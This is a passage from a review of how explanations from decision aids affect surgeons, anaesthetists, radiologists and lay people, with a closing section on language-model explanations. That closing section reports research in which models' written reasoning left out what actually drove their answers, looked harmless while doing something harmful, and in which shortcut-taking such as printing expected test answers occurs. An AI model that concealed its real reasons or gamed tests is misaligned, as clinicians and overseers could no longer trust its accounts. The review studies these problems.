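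Participants gave the thumbs-up version the highest scores for trust and ease of use. Choosing the spot themselves made some of them uncomfortable, and one said they would feel more responsible if the drone failed. When the drone left without explanation, participants were frustrated and saw a safety precaution as bad service. A message such as "No safe place to land, returning to depot" might have changed that, but Lingam and colleagues didn't test one.

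The study measured what recipients thought of a virtual drone that posed no danger, so it can't show whether they can recognise a safe landing spot. Recipients know the garden better than the operator does, but they probably know less about rotors and overhead wires, and wanting their parcel could influence their answers. A company that used those answers would need to ask about things recipients can see, such as whether people or animals are near the spot, and leave the decision to land with the operator.

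## Decision aids that explain surgical recommendations

If the surgeon decides to operate on her elderly patient despite the 30% risk of a serious complication, he will pass through the care of several other people. Software can inform their decisions too, and both the reader of the explanation and the time available change along the way:

| Decision | Who reads the explanation | Time available |
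|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | The surgeon and the patient | Days or weeks |
| How much blood to order, and how long to book the operating theatre | Surgeons, physicians and planners | Minutes or hours |
| What to watch and adjust during the operation | The anaesthetist and, in heart surgery, the perfusionist who runs the heart-lung machine | Seconds or minutes |
| Which drugs and fluids to give in intensive care | The intensive-care doctor | Minutes |

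Researchers have studied aids for all of these decisions, mostly with recorded or invented cases. Some measured how often clinicians followed the advice, and others measured how often clinicians were right. An explanation can lead clinicians to follow advice more often without making their decisions more accurate. To attribute any effect to the explanation, researchers also have to compare the explained prediction with the same prediction shown alone.

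### Grading a tumour and accepting a kidney

The grade of a glioma, a kind of brain tumour, helps the surgeon choose between removing as much as possible, taking a biopsy and waiting. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, including 21 residents. Each sorted up to 25 MRI scans into glioblastomas, the most aggressive grade, and lower-grade gliomas. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making these maps and picked SmoothGrad as the most faithful to the model.

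The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Since the heat map was the only new information at the last step, the experiment isolates its effect, and Jin and colleagues' counts of individual decisions show how little it did:

| Neurosurgeons' mistakes | When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | When the AI was right (670 decisions) |
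|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39 | 94 |
| With the prediction | 47 | 58 |
| With the prediction and heat map | 46 | 54 |

Seeing the AI's prediction led neurosurgeons to correct 36 mistakes and make 8 new ones. The first column dropped by only one in the last row, though it should have dropped sharply if the heat map had helped them notice when the AI was wrong. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps giving no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features.

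Some benefit of the heat maps may have gone undetected because the neurosurgeons saw them only after answering twice, and people are reluctant to revise an answer they have given. Many also had little interest in the maps. When asked before each one whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want a map when they disagreed with the AI.

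Kidney transplant surgeons have to decide whether to accept a donated kidney for a patient or wait for a better one, and the kidney deteriorates while they decide. *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons’ Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, by Getahun, Babaee and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that is still under way. Surgeons review anonymised real donor cases on a copy of the website where American hospitals receive kidney offers. They see an AI score before deciding, after making a first decision of their own, or not at all. Preliminary work suggests that surgeons will make the best decisions if they see the score after their own first decision, though they will decide fastest if they see it beforehand.

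The trial should show when to present a score, but its three conditions don't compare the same score with and without reasons. To measure success, the researchers will compare the surgeons' choices with the actual decisions and outcomes for these kidneys. But a surgeon who agrees with a past refusal may be repeating a mistake, since some kidneys that hospitals turn down would have worked.

### What patients make of a forecast

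Patients also have to decide whether to have surgery, and they may make up their minds before they meet the surgeon. In *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, Gould, Dowsey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had had a knee replacement at an Australian hospital, 11 of whom had suffered a complication. The patients said that by the time of the surgical consultation they saw surgery as their only option, so an AI risk prediction shown at that consultation may come too late to affect their decision.

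The patients still thought a decision aid could give them realistic expectations and personal figures to discuss with the surgeon, and some thought it might help them persuade a surgeon to operate. They didn't want anyone to use it to deny them treatment, and they wanted to choose whether to involve AI. Some doubted that software could account for the differences between people. For them, the most useful explanation might be a plain list of which of their conditions the forecast includes, so they could ask the surgeon about the rest.

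Cornaglia, Iaria and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Information and Surgery Decisions*, tested how personal forecasts affect choices. They asked 1,877 people in the UK, nearly all aged 50 or over, to imagine being Sam, a 76-year-old with heart disease, diabetes, kidney disease and a painful hip. Everyone read the general warnings that the National Health Service gives before a hip replacement. A random half also saw figures for Sam's risk of a long hospital stay, readmission within six months and death within 90 days. Separately, the researchers varied whether the options included physiotherapy as well as surgery and care from a family doctor.

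Without physiotherapy on offer, the forecasts cut the share choosing surgery from 89% to 83%. With it, the share went from 79% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who thinks that frail patients have too much surgery might call this a success. But the researchers had also asked participants how likely they thought each outcome was, and compared the answers with predictions from hospital records:

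| Average error in beliefs (percentage points) | General warnings only | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 10.0 too low | 3.8 too low |
| Readmission within six months | 4.2 too high | 12.4 too high |
| Death within 90 days | 4.0 too high | 5.3 too high |

The forecasts made people more pessimistic about every outcome, including the two they already feared too much. Some of them probably turned down surgery because they had misunderstood its risks. Cornaglia and colleagues used a model of participants' choices to express the harm from wrong beliefs as extra weeks on a waiting list. They found that the forecasts increased this harm by almost half a week. Not telling patients about physiotherapy did far more harm, equivalent to about four weeks.

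The wording may explain part of the misunderstanding. Participants saw the average patient's risk and how much higher Sam's was, but not the resulting figure. To use invented numbers, "2% on average, and 50% higher for you" means 3%, but someone could think the risk is much larger. A program that has calculated the 3% could display it. When the researchers showed everyone Sam's actual risks at the end of the experiment, 158 people changed their choice.

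This experiment compared forecasts with no forecasts, so it didn't test the effect of adding reasons to a forecast. Cornaglia and colleagues also can't separate the effect of personal figures from that of drawing attention to risk. Most participants came through Facebook and were imagining their pain, so unlike real patients, they could stop it at will.

### Ordering blood and booking the theatre

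Ordering too little blood before an operation can leave a bleeding patient waiting, while ordering too much ties up a scarce supply. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three displays of a decision aid on 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. In each case, the doctors ordered blood for a described patient, saw the aid's recommendation, and ordered again. The aid showed its recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart of the factors behind it, or with both the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Each doctor used all three versions, with six cases per version.

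The researchers measured acceptance by how far the doctors moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final order}-\text{first order}}{\text{recommended order}-\text{first order}}$$

A surgeon who first orders 2 units, sees a recommendation of 6 and changes her order to 5 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The averages rose with each addition to the display:

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
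|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors on the faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The senior doctors were the most sceptical of a result shown without an explanation, and the explanations influenced them most. All three versions included the result, so the study isolates what the explanations added. However, the clinical text always came with a SHAP chart and might work as well without it.

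A higher weight helps only if the recommendation is better than the doctor's first order. Suppose the surgeon who ordered 2 units was right and the recommendation of 6 was wrong. With the senior doctors' average weights, her final order would be about 3.4 units after seeing the result alone and 4.9 after reading the clinical explanation, which would roughly double the waste. The study reports acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether the final orders were better.

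*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* measured how well healthcare professionals predicted the length of operations, a task where doctors often know something the software doesn't. Hospitals have to make this prediction for each operation. If it is too short, the last patient of the day may go home untreated, and if it is too long, an expensive theatre stands empty. Participants saw either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation. In one setting they and the AI had the same information, and in the other the AI had less.

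Participants sensibly trusted the AI less when it had less information. Explanations raised their trust in both settings but did not consistently improve their forecasts, which is worrying when the AI lacks relevant information. For example, an AI might predict that an operation will take two hours and attribute this to the type of operation and the patient's weight, while the surgeon knows that scars from an earlier operation will slow her down. A chart of the AI's inputs can't show the scars, and its neat list of reasons may make the prediction look more complete than it is. A line stating "This forecast does not include previous operations" would be more useful to her than the chart.

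### Watching the patient during the operation

During the operation the anaesthetist watches, among much else, the oxygen in the patient's blood. A clip on the finger shows when it has fallen, but by then the anaesthetist can only react. Prescience, the best-known explained warning system in surgery, predicts the fall. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, built it from the minute-by-minute records of about 53,000 operations. It estimates the odds that blood oxygen will drop to 92% or below in the next five minutes and breaks the estimate down into factors. In their example, the odds are 2.4 times the usual level:

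$$\underbrace{1.9}_{\text{high BMI}}\times\underbrace{1.4}_{\text{low tidal volume}}\times\underbrace{0.75}_{\text{normal pulse}}\times\underbrace{1.2}_{\text{other factors}}\approx2.4$$

The largest factor is body mass index (BMI), which nobody can change in five minutes. The second largest is tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, which the anaesthetist can change. A chart that put changeable factors first would probably be more useful to someone who has to act than one that ranks factors by size. The anaesthetist would also have to find out why the breaths are shallow, because the chart can't show whether, for example, the breathing tube has a kink that needs straightening.

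Five practising anaesthetists tested Prescience on replayed recordings of operations. They estimated the risk that the patient's oxygen would fall, in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. They saw Prescience's estimate and the reasons for it in half of the cases, and nobody saw the same case twice. The table shows how often they gave a higher risk to a case in which oxygen fell than to one in which it didn't, where guessing would score 50%.

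| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 66% | 78% | 81% |

These are large gains in correctness, but the experiment doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because the anaesthetists always saw them together with the risk estimate. The last column suggests that most of the gain came from the estimate. Prescience alone did better than the anaesthetists who used it. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, so even with the explanations they evidently didn't know when to overrule it.

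Lundberg and colleagues estimate that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these falls in oxygen, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, which would mean 2.4 million more a year in the United States. They add that many of these falls may be preventable, since drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for 20% of the predicted risk. But like other attributions, that share doesn't show how many falls anaesthetists would prevent by changing those drugs and settings.

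Oxygen was also about to fall far more often in the recordings than in normal surgery, at a third of all moments during the operations. Suppose a warning system catches 30% of the falls and gives a false alarm at 5% of the other moments. Three out of four warnings would be right in the test recordings, but only about one in 18 would be right if oxygen were about to fall at 1% of moments. Reasons shown with each warning might then help the anaesthetist dismiss false alarms quickly, but nobody has tested this.

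Warnings can improve care without giving reasons. Lopes, Rocha and Guimarães-Pereira (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, report a randomised trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure. Patients spent 8.0 minutes with low pressure when their anaesthetists had the system and 32.7 minutes when they didn't. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* says that the algorithm behind one commercial system of this kind, the Hypotension Prediction Index, is secret, so clinicians can't inspect what causes an alert. The same review mentions monitors that reduce an anaesthetised patient's brain waves to a score from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists came to trust that score through trials and long experience, but they had to discover its failures one by one, such as the misleadingly high readings that ketamine can cause.

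In heart surgery, a perfusionist runs the pump that does the work of the patient's heart and lungs, adjusting it for hours amid competing alarms. For *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight perfusionists what help they would want from an AI. Four of them compared three ways of explaining a recommendation, and preferred a decision tree of yes-or-no checks to a table with the probability of each possible action or a counterfactual. One liked that the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". The perfusionists also wanted to be free to ignore the AI, because they might not have time to respond.

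Haas and colleagues interviewed cardiologists and other clinicians, who mostly preferred SHAP charts. This doesn't conflict with the finding about perfusionists, who never saw a SHAP chart. The two groups also do different work. A cardiologist reviewing a patient between appointments may want to know what is driving a risk. Haas and colleagues suggest showing her the chart by default, with counterfactuals one click away. A perfusionist has to choose an action right away, so a tree that ends in an action is more suitable.

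Experts on the research team, rather than a working AI, wrote the recommendations and the explanatory trees for the perfusionists, so each tree matched its recommendation perfectly. A real model might be too complicated for a small tree to represent exactly. The tree would then only approximate the model and could be wrong about it, as Rudin warns. Seelam and colleagues do not claim that trees lead to better decisions. Five perfusionists later completed 84% of a set of tasks on a prototype, but these were tasks such as finding a test result or opening an explanation.

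### Prescribing in intensive care

When a patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an intensive-care doctor has to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors disagree widely about the right doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each. Each case showed the patient's details, either alone or with one of three additions: what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the factors that most influenced them.

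Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion had no visible effect on what the doctors prescribed. The suggestion alone shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the explanation.

The intensive-care doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow explained advice. In the blood-ordering study, doctors' trust and satisfaction were correlated with their acceptance. A hospital therefore can't assume it can learn from a staff survey which explanations influence its doctors. Some of the intensive-care doctors said the listed factors made no physiological sense. If the explanation persuaded a few doctors and put off a few others, the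 average would hardly change.

The two studies may have found different results because they tested different kinds of explanation. The doctors ordering blood changed their answers most when they read an interpretation in terms they use at work, which the intensive-care doctors never got. Unlike the intensive-care study, the blood-ordering study also compared each doctor's first and second answers, which makes small changes easier to see.

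Neither result shows which doctors prescribed better, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose to compare their prescriptions with. Nagendran and colleagues report only influence on the doctors. For a drug that can harm at the wrong dose, it is more important to test whether explanations stop doctors from following bad recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on psychiatric medication that used deliberately bad recommendations, and explanations did not stop doctors from following them.

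### Many charts and few trials

Magouliotis and colleagues write that studies of risk models in cardiac surgery now routinely report SHAP, and that it is useful for exposing models that behave implausibly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, published in August 2026, describes a model of lung complications built on the records of 10,284 older patients. The model's three most important factors that doctors could influence all concerned how the ventilator was inflating the lungs, which is information an anaesthetist could plausibly use. But the review found no prospective trial that had compared how patients fared during or after surgery when AI was used with and without explanations.

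Researchers often test these explanations only by asking a few colleagues about them. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether weight-loss surgery will put diabetes into remission. Their average scores on seven questions ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, but the paper warns against taking these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

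*Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortage for surgical AI in general. Of the 55 publications it included, 47 were reviews and only 8 were original studies. There must be more original studies than that, because the list leaves out all of the experiments with surgeons and anaesthetists described above. Still, with so many more reviews than original studies, the field has probably spent more effort discussing these tools than trying them out. The paper concludes that prospective testing and use in real hospitals remain limited at every stage of surgery.

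A trial of explanations would be expensive, which may be part of the reason. If adding explanations to a warning reduced complications from 10% to 9% of patients, researchers would need about 27,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer if they measured something closer to the decision, such as minutes of low oxygen or the number of wrong recommendations that clinicians caught.

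### Rules that depend on the clinician's review

In the United States, software that gives medical advice can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. To be exempt, the software must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals from monitors. The professional must also be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

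The FDA explains this last condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its advice, what data they used, which patients it suits and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. This is closer to a global explanation together with a local one, so a SHAP chart alone would not satisfy it.

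Much of the software in these experiments could not use the exemption. The glioma program is excluded because it analyses images. Prescience uses monitor data to warn of events five minutes away, and the FDA doesn't extend the exemption to time-critical decisions, where a clinician may have no time to review anything. Forecasts that go straight to patients don't qualify either, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The blood-ordering aid is the most likely to qualify.

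Explanations had their clearest effect in that aid, where they led doctors to follow the software more. The law assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of the advice will depend on it less. Higher acceptance doesn't refute this, because the doctors may have checked the reasons and found them sound, but they may also have been persuaded by a fluent paragraph. Researchers could tell these apart by including wrong recommendations. If doctors are reviewing the basis, explanations should make them accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The neurosurgeons did see wrong recommendations, and they made 47 shared mistakes without explanations and 46 with them.

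The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that showing clinicians the basis of advice is enough to make their judgment independent, though one experiment with heat maps can't settle this for software that reads patient records. Requiring developers to disclose that basis still has some value, because a hospital's own experts can examine it at leisure. The requirement would protect patients better if developers also had to show how often clinicians using the software catch its mistakes.

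The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats much medical AI as high-risk. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits and disregard its advice. This wording is looser than the description in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, which calls explainability one of the Act's basic requirements for such systems. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output, so it doesn't treat information alone as enough to keep them alert.

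Hospitals will have to wait for these protections because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act emphasises clinicians' right to overrule the software, but this helps patients only when clinicians can tell which advice to disregard. Anaesthetists who changed Prescience's estimates usually made them less accurate. Human oversight can also weaken a patient's claim to an explanation. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. That right may not apply when a surgeon makes the final decision, as one almost always does, even if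 she did exactly what the software advised.

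## Explanations written by language models

Doctors ordering blood before surgery changed their orders most when a SHAP chart came with a paragraph in clinical terms. A large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to write one word after another, can produce such a paragraph for any patient in seconds.

The bars in a SHAP chart must add up to the prediction, but nothing forces a written explanation to match how the prediction was made. If the language model makes the diagnosis itself, its explanation may leave out the factor that decided it. If another program makes the diagnosis, the language model may get only the patient's details and the result. It then writes the reasons that usually go with such a result, though the program may have used different ones.

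A drone company could have a language model write its deviation reports. The model can report that wind forced a diversion if it is given the log of the planner's tests, but if it is given only the old and new routes, its explanation of the cause would be a guess.

Developers can reduce this risk by having the language model put a computed explanation into words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that do this. In one, a language model turns SHAP values into prose and a second model grades the text for accuracy and completeness. In the other, people found the prose more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. They also understood the model much better, but were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

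### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type their diagnoses.

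A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The first got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
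| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover advice with correct explanations and advice with faulty ones. Only the step-by-step version produced a clear gain over working alone. It also beat the diagnosis without an explanation by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

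Part of that advantage may come from more accurate diagnoses by GPT-4, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, if everyone copied it and nobody would have found it otherwise.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its correctness. After adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, they found that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw only a diagnosis. When they kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with only a diagnosis, a difference that could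 be due to chance. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

The advantage over the bare diagnosis also weakened when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for other factors. It was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, and it fell to 2.5 points when they adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers. Adjusting for length may be too strict, since step-by-step reasons are bound to be longer than a bare diagnosis.

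Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. This is true compared with the list of five, but not compared with the diagnosis alone, since radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong answer about equally often with and without the reasons. The reasons helped mostly because radiologists agreed with GPT-4 more often when it was right. Errors in the reasons didn't make them less likely to agree with a right diagnosis, which they gave 94% of the time when GPT-4's explanation was faulty and 91% when it was sound. The evidence on wrong diagnoses is thin because GPT-4 made only four with step-by-step reasons.

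The list of five did badly even though it resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence for every option. The list was ranked, so it still recommended one option, and radiologists often accepted a wrong first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors also stop thinking of other options because a list of five looks complete. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced synergy.

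### Written reasons for skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested written explanations on people with and without medical training. An image-recognition program made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, explained them. Other participants saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or only the prediction and the program's confidence in it.

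The 623 lay participants each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless moles. The program was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
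| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the program was right, the more harm it did when the program was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both cases. They had the best overall results because the program was usually right, but the overall differences between the four displays could be due to chance.

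Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons prevented about four more mistakes per 100 judgments and caused about one more. Lay people would therefore be worse off with written reasons if the added mistakes did nearly four times as much harm as the prevented ones. This is a realistic concern because a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Across all four displays, AI raised accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles but only about 1 point on melanomas.

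Lay participants had little chance of spotting a bad explanation. In one case, the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign that doctors look for. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. When the program was wrong, written explanations also made participants' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

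The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, naming three possible diagnoses from only a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the published study. Zewe's account for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, states that clinicians did best with only the prediction. This was true on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Adding written reasons could have lowered their accuracy by up to 21 points or raised it by up to 4.

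When the program was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people may use the explanation to form their initial opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy was already low. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another gets the same score, so the experiment may have made physicians look more resistant to the program's errors than they were.

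A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images the program also got right, and more students than physicians met this definition. But the definition would also include someone who ignored the program and didn't know enough to diagnose the other images.

Written reasons may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. In a clinic, an unsure physician could refer the patient to a dermatologist, but the experiment didn't offer that option.

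Xu and colleagues also varied the order. Half of the participants answered before seeing the program's answer, while the others saw the program's answer first and later reconsidered with it hidden. When the program's answer came first, the share of deferential lay participants rose by about 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians shown written reasons, the share rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so the increase represents about four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

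### Why the two experiments gave different answers

The results for radiologists and primary care physicians may not conflict. The confidence intervals of both experiments include gains of 0.3 to 4.4 points from adding reasons. If the true effect is that small, chance could have made it look large among the radiologists and negative among the primary care physicians.

The experiments also differed in whether the model that wrote the reasons also made the diagnosis. In radiology, GPT-4 did both, and asking for step-by-step reasons changed the diagnosis it gave. In dermatology, a separate program made the predictions and GPT-4V wrote the reasons, so asking for reasons couldn't make the predictions more accurate. This makes the dermatology study a better test of the effect of the reasons themselves. But GPT-4V had to defend whatever label the program chose, so it was likely to write convincing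 arguments for wrong labels.

The comparison groups also differed. In dermatology, physicians who got no written reasons still saw the program's confidence, while in radiology the comparison group saw a diagnosis with no confidence score. Li and Steyvers found that people can use a good confidence score to decide when to accept advice, so the written reasons may have added less in dermatology.

Expertise probably matters, but a medical degree is too crude a measure of it. The radiologists were working in their own field, while the primary care physicians were not dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) supports this view. The 76 dermatologists in the study were right 79.9% of the time with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse.

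The tasks also gave participants different things to check. In the example Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4's reasons for diagnosing an eye cancer mostly repeat findings from the case description, such as a mass behind the eye and others in the liver. A radiologist can quickly confirm these findings and judge whether they support the diagnosis. Lay people checking whether a mole's border was irregular had to make a judgment for which they had little basis.

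### Persuasive wording and newer tests

Fluent explanations may make people rely more on an AI even if nobody designs them to persuade. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them.

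Marusich and colleagues expected people to rely more on the predictions as the wording of the explanations became more persuasive, but the neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy was about the same in all four conditions.

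People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only once the full text was on the screen, so the total delay was even longer. This delay would matter to a drone operator with 30 seconds to decide. About 30% of people did better than GPT-4o when given the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when given persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

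OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models than GPT-4, GPT-4V and GPT-4o. People would benefit more often from relying on more accurate models. If lay people reacted to written reasons as they did in the skin experiment, but the program were right 95% of the time instead of 83%, their average gain in accuracy would rise from 7.7 to 11.7 points. They would still lose 21 points on the cases it got wrong.

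Better models may not write very different explanations. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and found the predictions and text similar enough that they don't expect people to react differently, but they didn't test this by showing the newer text to participants.

More recent experiments suggest that physicians can also be misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model was right and the physicians were wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if its citations supported the answer and 34% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physicians were right, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if the model's answer had a supporting citation and 92% if it didn't.

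These physicians started with much higher accuracy than those who judged skin images, so it had more room to fall, which may be why their mistakes showed up. The result is an association, because physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to judge that it did. The model's help still led to almost five times as many beneficial changes as harmful ones.

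*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined people who could not verify a language model's answer. Some saw a reasoning trace, the text that many newer models write before they answer, and others saw an explanation written after the answer. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 participants examined reasoning in several formats, some of it with planted errors. The formats ranked differently on how much people preferred them, how successfully people checked the reasoning, and how well people's trust matched its correctness.

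### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) urges anyone who uses traces as evidence to run and report such tests, because a trace may not represent how the model reached its answer.

A language model writes from beginning to end, so a trace can affect the answer only if it is written first. Reasons written after the answer may still describe its cause correctly. In the example from the radiology experiment, GPT-4 names the cancer in its first sentence and gives the "steps" afterwards. Marusich and colleagues also told GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation.

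*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting new reasoning into a model's trace changed its answers. The researchers then asked the model to explain the changed answers and collected 30,000 responses. With the most extreme insertions, more than 90% of the explanations did not acknowledge the inserted reasoning.

A language model's explanation could easily mislead a surgeon if it omits something that influenced the model's answer. Suppose a colleague's note in the patient's record advises against surgery, and this leads the model to advise against it too. The model's explanation might list the patient's kidney function and heart attack but leave out the note. If the surgeon has already spoken to the colleague, she may count the colleague's opinion twice.

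Showing her the trace might help, but traces can be incomplete. The same paper cites earlier research in which models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias, or wrote harmless-looking traces while doing something harmful.

Training can make reasoning traces less informative. This happened at Google when it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A shortcut means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that just prints a test's expected answers.

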